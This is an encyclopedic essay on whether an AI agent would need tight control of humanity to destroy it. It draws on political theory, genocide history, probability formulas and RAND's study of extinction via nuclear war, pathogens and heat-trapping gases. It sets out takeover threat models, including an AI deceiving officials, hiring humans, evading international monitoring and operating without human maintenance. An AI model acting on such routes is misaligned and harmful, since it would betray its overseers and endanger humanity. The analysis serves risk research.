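# Whether a powerful agent must tightly control humanity to destroy it

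## What counts as tight control, partial control and destruction

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a powerful agent would need tight control of humanity to destroy it. Some argue that killing everyone would require the sustained cooperation or close control of so many people that even a very capable AI would probably fail. Others argue that controlling a few people, machines or resources could be enough, or that humanity could die out through a chain of events that nobody directs.

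The dispute arises from a warning that does not specify how AI would destroy humanity. In 2023 several hundred AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to become a global priority. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on advanced AI and its dangers, recounts this and adds that researchers have described the paths from a loss of control over AI to catastrophe only in general terms. Many people who hear the warning ask how extinction would happen. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tries to answer them with a catalogue of scenarios. Whether such scenarios withstand scrutiny depends in part on what a writer means by control and destruction, and writers' definitions of both vary considerably.

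### Four things an agent might control

The agent is usually an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out long tasks by acting through software, machines or people. The same question applies to a government or small group that has such systems. The agent might control most people, a few people in key positions, or machines and resources, or it might control only the first event in a chain.

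*Tight control* is the ability to direct what most people do, reliably and over time, including people who resist. An example would be an AI-run world government whose orders to work, move or give up food take effect in every country. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter describe something close to this, an AI that gains "total control over humanity (to the point of making everyone defenseless)" and then causes or allows extinction. Their wording arguably sets a lower bar, however. If an AI had disabled every army and power station, people would be defenceless, but they could still hide, move about and refuse orders. Tight control requires that the AI can also make people do what it wants. The claim that an AI must make humanity defenceless before destroying it is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it must first tightly control humanity.

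*Partial control* is command over some people, machines, resources or decisions, while most people stay outside it. An AI might deceive the few officials who hold authority over nuclear weapons. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, treated this as a serious risk in its 2025 study of AI and extinction. Partial control can also be over machines and resources. In one scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, robots that dominate the economy cover farmland with solar panels until the food runs out. Control can be narrower still, covering only a first event and nothing that follows. In another of their scenarios, national leaders have written "red lines" into fleets of military drones, and one border violation sets off a counterattack, then a larger one, and eventually a world war.

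The less an agent controls, the more it depends on other causes to destroy humanity. A military chain of command carries out the deceived officials' orders, hunger kills people once the farmland is gone, and each side's programmed responses escalate the drone war. An account of any route to destruction has to cover both the agent's control and the other causes, since a small amount of control achieves little unless something already in the world extends its effects.

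Payment and persuasion also belong under partial control. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever tasks it needed. Those people could still quit, talk or refuse, which tight control would prevent. At the far end of the range, no agent controls the outcome. This is an *undirected process*, a chain of events that no one plans or steers as a whole, though each step may be someone's choice. The farmland scenario is an example, because no one in it sets out to kill humanity.

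In writing on AI safety, "loss of control" normally means that humans can no longer control an AI system, whereas tight control means that an AI controls humans. An AI could be impossible to switch off without everybody obeying it. The *International AI Safety Report* offers a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without the internet collapsing. It also notes that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without any loss of control, for example through malicious use. The term *takeover* is narrower and means that an AI system, or a group of them, gains power that humans can no longer take back. Even a takeover might stop short of tight control, if the AI permanently held the factories, weapons and power stations but left most people to their own affairs.

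### Three outcomes

"Destroying humanity" can refer to at least three outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines *extinction* as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. In an *irreversible collapse of civilisation*, people may survive but can never again preserve or restore a viable civilisation, even one unlike the present one. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humanity has lost its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it, though people could still be healthy and materially comfortable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists much the same outcomes in describing the view that humanity would lose control of a superintelligent AI.

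Anyone predicting extinction has to account for every survivor, including people on remote islands and in shelters. For collapse or disempowerment, the hard part is showing that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, so failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove that it is permanent. People who hand decisions to machines are not disempowered as long as they keep a working means of changing the arrangement.

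In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND work, considers a hypothetical disease that kills 99.99 per cent of people. In a population of more than eight billion, over 800,000 would survive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The disease could well bring down civilisation, but it would not end the human race. Conversely, humanity might be permanently disempowered without any deaths.

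Claims about control also depend on whether the agent seeks extinction or only power. To cause extinction, it must somehow reach *isolated survivors*, the groups that escape a catastrophe through distance, shelter or quarantine and could rebuild a population. An agent that only wants power can ignore them, so their survival would make a prediction of extinction false but hardly affect a prediction of takeover. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a question-and-answer page on AI safety, says that an AI might not go out of its way to target remote communities, because they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild.

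Some simple probability makes the relation between the outcomes more exact. Sienicki and Sienicki treat "existential catastrophe" as the event that at least one of the three outcomes occurs:

E = E(extinction) ∪ E(collapse) ∪ E(disempowerment)

The probability of E can never be lower than the probability of extinction, but it can be much higher. Suppose, with invented figures and ignoring collapse, that a development carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance of disempowerment. The chance of at least one would be between 20 and 21 per cent, depending on how far the two overlap. Someone told only "about 20 per cent" could not tell how much of it was extinction. It is also a mistake to multiply the chances of escaping each outcome to get the chance of escaping all three, because that assumes the outcomes are independent, and one process could plausibly cause several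 of them.

Published estimates often don't make clear whether they refer to extinction or to loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, says that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. It lists the "p(doom)" of Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, as 10 to 20 per cent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a newspaper report that gives the same range as his estimate of human extinction within three decades. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who expected everyone to survive without power could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. Dung, in *The argument for near-term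 human disempowerment through AI*, treats extinction as one form of permanent disempowerment.

Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" for events that kill all *or almost all* humans, and they exclude extinction through falling birth rates. In their drone war almost everyone dies, and in a scenario about engineered disease most people do. Both would be unprecedented catastrophes, but on the strict definition neither is extinction unless the survivors also die out.

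### Necessary or sufficient

"Tight control is necessary" means that no agent could cause the death of every human being without, at some stage, directing what most people do. "Partial control is sufficient" means that there is at least one way an agent could do it while commanding only some people, machines or resources. The two claims contradict each other, and the first is harder to establish. A single way to cause extinction without tight control would refute it, but showing that many such ways fail would not prove it, because another might succeed.

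Vermeer and his colleagues began from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single valid scenario would have disproved it. Critch and Tsimerman find the same asymmetry when they consider defence. They sort omnicides into five classes by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, an AI or nobody. Every possible case falls into at least one class, so people must block all five to survive.

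A counterexample to the claim that tight control is necessary has to be feasible, because the claim concerns means that an agent could actually use. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone without controlling anyone, but a chance impact is not such a means. The counterexample also has to end in the outcome under discussion, so a route that leaves 800,000 people alive does not refute a claim about extinction. Finally, the route must not require tight control at any stage. A plan might start with partial control, by deceiving a handful of officials, but may well require tight control later if it relies on millions of soldiers following orders for years against people who fight back.

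Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a single consequential action could matter without prolonged operation or sophisticated planning, but they insist that each step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs a separate argument. Evidence that an agent could start a disaster is weak evidence that the disaster would kill everyone, and a possible route to extinction may still be very unlikely. Tight control could be unnecessary in principle and yet make extinction far more probable. If so, people who doubt that an AI could obtain such control could not rule out extinction on that basis, but they would still have a good reason to think it less likely.

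### Three positions

One position holds that control is necessary and hard to get. Of the writers discussed here, Vermeer comes closest to it. He considers extinction through AI possible but immensely difficult, and lists control over key physical systems and the ability to persuade humans to help among the requirements. These amount to partial control, because they don't include the obedience of most people. His work supports the claim that extinction would be hard to bring about more than the claim that the need for tight control makes it hard.

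A rival position holds that control is necessary but that an agent can get it easily. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million people that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam had killed about 1,150. On this argument, an AI that had gained power in a comparable way could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace. This makes control the easiest route to extinction, but not necessarily the only one. Cohen and Hutter also describe control coming before extinction, but they expect this only from certain kinds of AI. They see the danger in systems that plan over the long term and pursue goals as competently as possible. They think systems trained to imitate human behaviour would probably not follow this path, partly because no human has ever gained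 total control over humanity. A commenter objected that people have lacked the ability to rule everyone, but not necessarily the wish. If the objection is sound, the historical record gives some support to those who think such control is hard to obtain.

The remaining position is that control over people is unnecessary. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes a version that starts from a premise the sceptics share, that projects to end humanity have been at a disadvantage until now because large projects needed many people to cooperate. The argument is that AI will let such projects go ahead with very few people. The list also includes the objection that this identifies an effect without showing how strong it is. Critch and Tsimerman go further, since their unintended scenario needs neither a project nor anyone in charge of one. Vermeer, however, writes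 that none of the cases his team examined could happen by accident.

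## Why killing on a vast scale has needed many cooperating people

The argument for tight control starts from the need for cooperation that has so far held back anyone who wanted to end humanity. It has no single author, but its usual parts fit into four premises:

1. Rulers and mass killers depend on the obedience of many other people.
2. The more people a plan needs, the likelier it is that some of them will refuse, leak the plan or resist it.
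3. Killing everyone would need more people than any plan in history.
4. Those people would be helping to kill themselves and everyone they care about, so they would have more reason to refuse than any earlier accomplices.

If all four hold, a plan to kill everyone would almost certainly fail unless the agent behind it could force the helpers to keep working. Tight control means directing most people, so forcing the helpers would amount to tight control only if there were enough of them. A plan that needed a million unwilling helpers would be very hard to carry out, but more than 99.9 per cent of humanity would still be outside the agent's control.

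### Obedience from La Boétie to Arendt

The idea that rulers depend on the ruled is nearly five centuries old. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, the French lawyer La Boétie asks how whole nations can suffer under a tyrant who "has no other power than the power they give him". He wrote it in the 1540s, according to the French national library's entry for the work, *Discours de la servitude volontaire*.

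Part of La Boétie's answer is that four or five people keep the tyrant in place, rather than soldiers and weapons. He then speaks of six, who have six hundred profiting under them. The six hundred maintain six thousand, whom they promote and put in charge of provinces. The figures are illustrative, but they show how few people a ruler may need to control in person. In this example, the tyrant deals directly with six of the more than 6,600 people who hold the country down. Each layer has its own reasons for managing the layer below. Habit also helps keep people obedient. La Boétie observes that the first generation submits to force, while later ones, having known nothing else, do willingly what their predecessors were forced to do.

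Two centuries later Hume reached a similar view in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argues that the governed outnumber their governors and so always have force on their side, which leaves the governors with only opinion to support them. By opinion he chiefly means people's beliefs that the government serves their interests and that it has a right to rule. Even a despot, in his account, needs willing guards, though not a willing population. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals, against their wishes, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

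Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, separates power from violence. Power, in her sense, is people's ability to act together, so it belongs to a group and vanishes when the group breaks up. Violence relies on implements and, up to a point, doesn't need many people. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, but this advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police are prepared to use those weapons. In the Hungarian revolution, she notes, the arms changed hands within a few hours. She concludes that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs a secret police and informers, and a foreign occupier tries to set up a government of local collaborators, like Vidkun Quisling's in German-occupied Norway.

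Arendt makes an exception for robot soldiers, which would eliminate the human factor and could conceivably "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". She had in mind a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was badly wrong about the timing. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, applies the passage to AI and drones, which he thinks would greatly help authoritarian regimes that rely on violence. Arendt's claim about obedience therefore holds only as long as machines cannot replace the soldiers and officials who carry out violence.

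Her essay also gives limited support to an argument about extinction, because it is mainly about ruling. She thinks violence can always destroy power but can never create it. She writes that if Gandhi had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of Britain, the outcome would have been massacre and submission. A ruler who wants taxes and harvests needs living, obedient subjects, but someone who wants those subjects dead needs only the people who do the killing. The argument therefore has to rest on the killer's need for accomplices, not on the obedience of the victims, which puzzled La Boétie.

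### Whether better weapons need fewer people

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks the enormous improvement in weapons since La Boétie's time has not reduced the number of accomplices a killer needs. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 post on The Technium that he has since updated for AI, he proposes that an individual's power to kill others has not increased over time. He asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill alone, and he looked through a long list of rampage killers. He found no case of one person killing more than hundreds, whether with old means such as fire and poison or new ones such as machine guns and drones.

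Kelly suspects that the same holds for teams. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or about 150 each, and fewer per person if one counts the leaders and supporters behind them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people. Kelly puts the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki at between 100,000 and 400,000, or one to three for each person involved.

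Kelly argues that killing more people at once is more complex and takes more cooperation, which attracts more resistance. A more powerful technology therefore takes more people to turn into a weapon, giving society more chances to stop them. Anyone trying to build a weapon that let one person kill thousands would need money and skilled colleagues, and both come with social pressure against the project. Society also makes existing technology safer as it spreads, for example by keeping explosives away from homes. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who complains that the list of existential threats has grown too long, took up Kelly's claim in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

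Kelly's evidence on individuals is fairly good, since a lone killer with tens of thousands of victims would be hard to overlook. His evidence on teams is weaker, because dividing actual deaths by the size of the original workforce leaves out the deaths that later weapons could cause. The 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project built the factories and did the research for every later American bomb as well as the first few. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, so the number of workers per potential death fell steeply, even though nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

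The hijackers pose a different problem for Kelly's rule, because they used airliners, which depend on thousands of engineers, mechanics and air traffic controllers who never agreed to help. Kelly acknowledges that the hijackers succeeded by turning an existing technology into a weapon, but he counts only the people in the plot. Someone with a handful of accomplices can misuse a technology even if it takes a huge workforce to build and run.

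Kelly also concedes that cheap superhuman AI might one day do the work of the hundreds of helpers a lone villain would need. He answers that society could use the same AI to identify and block the villain. That may be true, but safety would then depend on defenders keeping ahead of attackers rather than on the villain's need for accomplices.

### The arithmetic of refusal

A simple formula captures the idea that large numbers are a safeguard. Suppose that a plan needs *n* people, that each of them independently refuses or leaks with probability *q*, and that one refusal or leak is enough to stop it. Then:

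P(the plan stays intact) = (1 − q)^n

| People needed | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

Even great loyalty only delays a plan's collapse. A plan with 200,000 participants has an even chance of staying intact only if no more than about one person in 290,000 would refuse or talk. If extinction needed millions of helpers, it would be nearly impossible by this formula without some way to override their refusals.

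The result depends heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. Suppose instead that everyone hears the same cover story, which has a 90 per cent chance of holding. If it holds, nobody has a reason to refuse; if it fails, each person refuses with probability 10 per cent. The average refusal rate is still 1 per cent, as in the table's first column of results, but with 1,000 people the plan now stays intact about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 0.004 per cent under independence. More generally, because (1 − q)^n is a convex function of q, letting q vary for everyone together around the same average can only raise the chance that nobody refuses.

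Deception can give many people's cooperation a single cause. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know they were building a bomb, so they had no chance to refuse. A single policy of secrecy kept them ignorant, and a public disclosure would have informed them all at once.

Fear also makes people's decisions depend on one another. Hume points out that a tyrant has only one man's strength, so his subjects fear him because of the opinions they presume others hold. Each obeys partly because he expects the rest to obey. According to Arendt, terror works best on people who have no organised ties to one another, and informers keep them that way because anyone might be one. These expectations can also collapse suddenly, which is how Arendt describes the start of a revolution. Fear therefore makes both complete obedience and mass refusal more likely than the formula implies.

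Division of labour changes *q*, the chance that each person refuses. If a planner splits the work among ten times as many people, each task may look harmless enough to make each person only a tenth as likely to refuse. The plan is then about as likely to stay intact as it was with fewer people. If *q* is 1/*n*, for instance, that chance is about 37 per cent whether the plan needs a thousand people or a million.

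The formula also assumes that a single defection ends the plan, which fits a secret plot better than an open campaign. Even secret plans can survive leaks. The Manhattan Project produced its bombs even though Soviet spies got information out of it. In an open campaign, a leak hardly matters, and organisers can replace people who refuse. If they approach 200,000 people and one in ten refuses, about 180,000 remain, so a campaign that needs 150,000 will almost certainly go ahead. Approaching more people makes that even more likely.

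### Many perpetrators in Rwanda

In the Rwandan genocide, between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists and the people they mobilised openly killed at least half a million Tutsi with simple weapons. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators for *The Order of Genocide* (2006), estimates that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part, equivalent to about 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men. Earlier guesses ranged from tens of thousands to three million.

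With half a million deaths, this is two to three deaths per perpetrator. At the same rate, killing eight billion people would take around three billion perpetrators, which would look very much like tight control of humanity. Rwanda therefore supports the premise that extinction would need more people than any earlier plan, as long as the killers have nothing better than machetes, clubs and guns.

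The Rwandan genocide gives much less support to the idea that involving many people makes a plan fail. If each recruit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing, the formula would give a campaign of 200,000 people about two chances in a billion of staying intact. Straus estimates that more than four in five adult Hutu men took no part, yet the killing still went ahead. The organisers had no secret to protect, since extremists called for violence over the radio. The genocide ended because the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front won the civil war, not because recruits refused.

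Straus's account of recruitment helps explain why. After unknown attackers shot down the president's plane on 6 April and the civil war resumed, hardliners took control of the state and urged attacks on Tutsi. In each locality, officials and other influential men took up the call, often with help from a few violent people. They recruited at meetings, in markets and from house to house, and men usually joined in groups, in front of people they knew. Those who did not take part risked fines, damage to their property or violence. The perpetrators Straus interviewed mostly cited pressure from other Hutu and fear of the rebels, and much less often a long-standing hatred of Tutsi.

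Convicted killers have a reason to stress the pressure on them, so their accounts may overstate it. But house-to-house recruitment is hard to reconcile with the idea that each man decided independently. The organisers also had much less than tight control of the population. They needed enough men in each place, but the killing could go ahead even if most people stayed at home.

Rwanda leaves the argument untested in one respect, because it does not show how people behave when they know that a plan would kill them too. The perpetrators expected to live. Extremists presented the killing of Tutsi as self-defence, so the men who took part could believe that they were protecting their families.

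### Many hands without close command

The local leaders in Straus's account could cite calls from the national authorities. The historian Ian Kershaw describes a looser relationship between Hitler and his subordinates in Nazi Germany. The title of his essay *Working Towards the Führer* (1993) comes from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an official in the Prussian agriculture ministry. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended, so everyone had a duty to work towards him along the lines he would wish.

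Kershaw argues that much of the regime worked this way. Hitler disliked routine administration and often left his aims vague. Party bosses, civil servants and the SS competed for his favour by guessing what he wanted and proposing measures more radical than their rivals'. After Germany annexed western Poland, Hitler told the regional party chiefs there that he wanted their territories made German within ten years and would not ask how they did it. Two of them, Arthur Greiser and Albert Forster, chose quite different methods and quarrelled over them.

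The murder of disabled people grew partly through the same kind of initiative. Officials in Hitler's party chancellery passed him a family's petition for the death of a disabled infant, then used the case as a precedent for a wider programme. By August 1941 its staff had gassed about 70,000 adult patients. By then the secret had leaked and a Catholic bishop had denounced the killings from the pulpit, and Hitler halted the gassing. Staff at many institutions kept killing patients by other means, largely on local initiative. The leak and the protest had real effects, but mainly on the killing that depended on a central order.

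If Kershaw is right, the number of people involved in a crime is a poor guide to how closely anyone commands them. A leader can state an aim and leave others to fill in the details, so even a plan with hundreds of thousands of participants may need only partial control. But Hitler still mattered in Kershaw's account. He approved the most important steps, and the others were competing for his authority. They also expected to gain something, whether promotion or a future they believed in. A plan for the death of every human being offers neither to anyone who understands it, so subordinates would have to work towards some other aim without seeing where it led.

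### Torres's criticism and what survives it

Phil (now Émile) Torres, who writes on existential threats, wrote a long critique of Pinker's chapter about them. Torres argues that several dangerous technologies are becoming both more powerful and more accessible, so more individuals and small groups can do ever greater harm. If so, Kelly and Pinker are wrong about the direction of the trend, at least for those technologies. Torres also accuses Pinker of ignoring an "observation selection effect". Nobody is left to record a catastrophe that kills everyone, so its absence from history is weak evidence that it is unlikely. This is a fair reason not to take comfort from humanity's survival so far, but it does not weaken Kelly's evidence about lone killers, because an attack in which one person killed 100,000 people would have left plenty of witnesses.

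Pinker's answer, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), deals mostly with AI and his use of quotations, and does not defend Kelly's claim. He does argue that nobody builds a complex technology to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, and adds that even his food processor has a safety guard. Kelly similarly writes that society removes opportunities for mass harm as it refines a technology. Safety guards are a good answer to careless design, but they are less reassuring about people who want to do harm and are willing to remove them.

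The security expert Schneier raises a related objection in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, a 2017 post about Pinker's earlier work on the decline of violence. Schneier accepts that violence has declined over the long term, but argues that Pinker's trends describe the average person with average technology, while the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. In his view, as a group grows and it becomes easier for one member to destroy it, it becomes nearly certain that someone will.

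This is the refusal formula in reverse. If *N* people each have the means to destroy everyone, and each independently uses them with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With eight billion people and a probability of one in a billion, that chance is above 99.9 per cent. If only a million people had the means, it would be 0.1 per cent. Although a plan that needs everyone's cooperation is less likely to succeed when more people are involved, the danger grows with numbers when any one person is enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this second possibility in his "vulnerable world hypothesis". Schneier acknowledges that technology has not reached that point, and his example assumes a weapon that Kelly doubts is feasible.

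Torres and Schneier both mainly challenge the premise that killing everyone would need more participants than any earlier plan. The premise seems sound for methods that kill people one by one, or one town at a time. It is unproven as a general law, because the number of participants needed depends on the available means, and we can't tell from past weapons what future ones will require. Still, neither critic shows that a few people could cause extinction. A weapon that let one person kill a million would be a terrifying change from anything in Kelly's list, but it would kill only about one in every eight thousand people.

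Their criticism doesn't challenge the claim that rulers depend on obedience, since neither of them is concerned with ruling, although Arendt's point about robot soldiers already limits how far that dependence extends. More participants bring more refusals on average, but Rwanda is strong evidence that a campaign can continue despite a great many refusals. The premise that helpers would be killing themselves is harder to dismiss. The organisers of past genocides could promise their recruits safety or reward, but no one could honestly promise either to people helping to cause human extinction. An agent that needed human helpers would have to force them, keep them from understanding what they were part of, or rely on the very few people who would want to do it anyway.

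## Why reaching the last survivors is hard

The second argument for tight control concerns the victims. People are numerous and live in almost every environment on land. In any catastrophe that takes time, some will flee, seal themselves off or close a border. An agent that wanted everyone dead would have to stop them, and on this argument it could do so only by controlling what people do in every inhabited place.

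The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because an agent can stop people from escaping without giving them orders. Machines might hunt for survivors, or the danger might spread wherever people went. The argument holds only if an agent without tight control could do neither.

### How few survivors would be enough

Vermeer's hypothetical disease kills 99.99 per cent of people, and each further nine in that percentage would divide the survivors by ten.

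| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

The last survivors would also be harder to reach than most people. Most people live close to many others, so one attack or infection can reach many of them at once. The last few thousand would be those whom every earlier attack or infection had missed.

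The same death toll could lead to recovery or to extinction, depending on where the survivors were. If the 820,000 were scattered at random, a city of a million would have about 100 of them, most villages would have none, and many survivors would die alone. If they were the inhabitants of a few islands that had closed their ports in time, they would still have families, farms and neighbours. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has died out, since the first may still have living members and perhaps some technical means of saving itself.

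Biologists use the term *minimum viable population* for the smallest group with a good chance of lasting a given time. Nobody knows the figure for humans precisely. Vermeer doesn't show how he arrived at his "few thousand" in Scientific American. Under an old rule of thumb in conservation biology, a population needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. The total population has to be larger, because not everyone has children. Much smaller groups have sometimes done well. Fewer than 30 people settled on Pitcairn Island in 1790, after the mutiny on the *Bounty*. Despite murderous feuds, their community had grown to nearly 200 by 1856, with a handful of newcomers. But Pitcairn had fertile soil and an undamaged climate, and ships called there.

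A small population would also stay small for a long time. A group of 5,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year would still number fewer than 750,000 after five centuries. Vermeer and his colleagues write in their full study, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), that the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. An agent might therefore cause extinction without reaching the last survivors, if a later drought or epidemic killed them. But it could not count on that, and the survivors might spread out again first.

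### Bombs, disease and heat

RAND released the full study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, in May 2025. Its starting hypothesis was that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. This hypothesis rests on the same premises as the second argument. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon thought humans were too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

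The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, and Vermeer says they set aside their scepticism about AI to look for ways it could succeed. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, or any outcome short of complete extinction, such as the collapse of society. They examined what an AI could do with three threats commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

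Vermeer's team found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI could launch them all, Vermeer writes, the explosions could not reach everyone, and the warheads are too few to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Fires in the most fuel-rich places would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team expected some people to survive the resulting nuclear winter, though that judgement depends on uncertain climate models.

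According to The Sociable, the study considers several ways an AI might bring about such a war: governments might build AI into nuclear decisions, an AI might mislead officials with propaganda or false technical data, or it might gain unauthorised access to nuclear systems. How the AI gets the missiles launched makes little difference to the number of survivors. If the study is right about the physical effects, even complete control over every missile crew would leave people alive.

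This limit applies to the weapons that exist now. At a panel discussion that The Debrief covered, RAND researcher Geist agreed that today's arsenals probably could not cause extinction. He added that a determined country could apparently build an arsenal that might, through fallout and other effects.

The team was less certain about disease. Vermeer thinks that engineered pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal and that an AI could spread them rapidly around the world. He sees the main obstacle as communities that would isolate themselves once they recognised a species-ending pandemic. An AI would have to infect those communities or kill them some other way. In the study, the team could not determine whether disease is a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. They add that the infrastructure an AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people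 had died.

If an AI sped up ordinary global warming, people could move to cooler regions, even to the poles. But industry can also make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The study calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute.

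A team that expected to find nothing found one candidate scenario. It would require control of a great deal of chemical manufacturing and a way to evade international monitoring, but most people could live as they pleased until the heat arrived. If the estimate is sound and the project is feasible, this would be a counterexample to the claim that an agent must tightly control humanity to destroy it.

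The feasibility of Vermeer's scenario is harder to believe. In 2018 atmospheric scientists used air samples alone to show that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that an international treaty had banned, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Vermeer's scenario involves more than ten thousand times that amount, so keeping it secret looks very difficult. But the extra CFC-11 had been entering the air for several years before the scientists published, and detecting the gas in Vermeer's scenario would not remove it from the air.

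### When all the groups share one danger

The odds that at least one group survives look very reassuring as long as each group's fate is independent of the others'. Distance can save people from bombs, and quarantine can save them from infection, but neither helps against a hotter atmosphere, which affects every group at once.

Suppose that *k* isolated groups each survive with probability *s*, independently of one another. Then:

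P(all groups die) = (1 − s)^k

If each group has only a 5 per cent chance of survival, the probability that all of them die is about 60 per cent with ten groups, 0.6 per cent with 100, and practically zero with 1,000. With 100 or more groups, humanity would therefore almost certainly survive, even though any one group would almost certainly die. This calculation uses the refusal formula from the argument about accomplices, with groups in place of helpers, and it goes wrong for the same reason.

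Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance of some common cause that kills every group, and that if it doesn't strike, each group survives independently with a probability of 10 per cent. Each group's overall chance of survival is still 5 per cent. But the probability that all 100 die is now just over 50 per cent, up from 0.6 per cent. If *c* is the probability of the common cause, and *s* now means a group's chance of survival without it, the general formula is:

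P(all groups die) = c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^k

More groups reduce only the second term. Even a million shelters could not bring the result below *c*.

The geological record suggests that common causes on this scale are possible. A scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. Shared systems can also be a common cause. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that essential institutions may fail together when they depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision procedures. A network of shelters that all ran on the same software, or bought their air filters from the same factory, would offer less protection than its size suggested. People who live without such systems would not have this weakness.

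Dependence between risks can also leave more survivors. RAND researchers expect that a capable adversary might use several methods together, so that one reaches people whom another misses. If two methods each spared one person in 10,000, and surviving one did not affect the chance of surviving the other, about 80 people would be left in the world. But people who escape one catastrophe because they live somewhere remote will often escape the next for the same reason. At the extreme, if both methods spared exactly the same people, the second would kill nobody and 820,000 would remain.

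The formulas so far treat the catastrophe as a single event, which leaves out what an agent might do afterwards. Suppose that 100 groups are in hiding and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year. The probability that all have died is about 60 per cent after 50 years and above 99 per cent after a century. These figures are only illustrative, since survivors could improve their defences or found new groups. Still, an agent with no need to stop could eventually succeed with a fairly poor search, even against groups that could easily outlast a war or an epidemic.

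### The four conditions

Vermeer and his colleagues arrived at four things that an AI would need to wipe out humanity:

1. It would need extinction as its objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide its actions for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating without people to maintain it.

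They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The fourth is needed because society would collapse well before the last person died, and the AI would then have to kill the survivors with no one to run its power stations or repair its machines. Whether machines could do this is a separate dispute.

If they could, the agent would not need tight control, because it could send machines to look for survivors instead of making people obey. The RAND conditions therefore support the idea that the last survivors are hard to reach, but they imply that the difficulty is for the agent to keep operating long enough.

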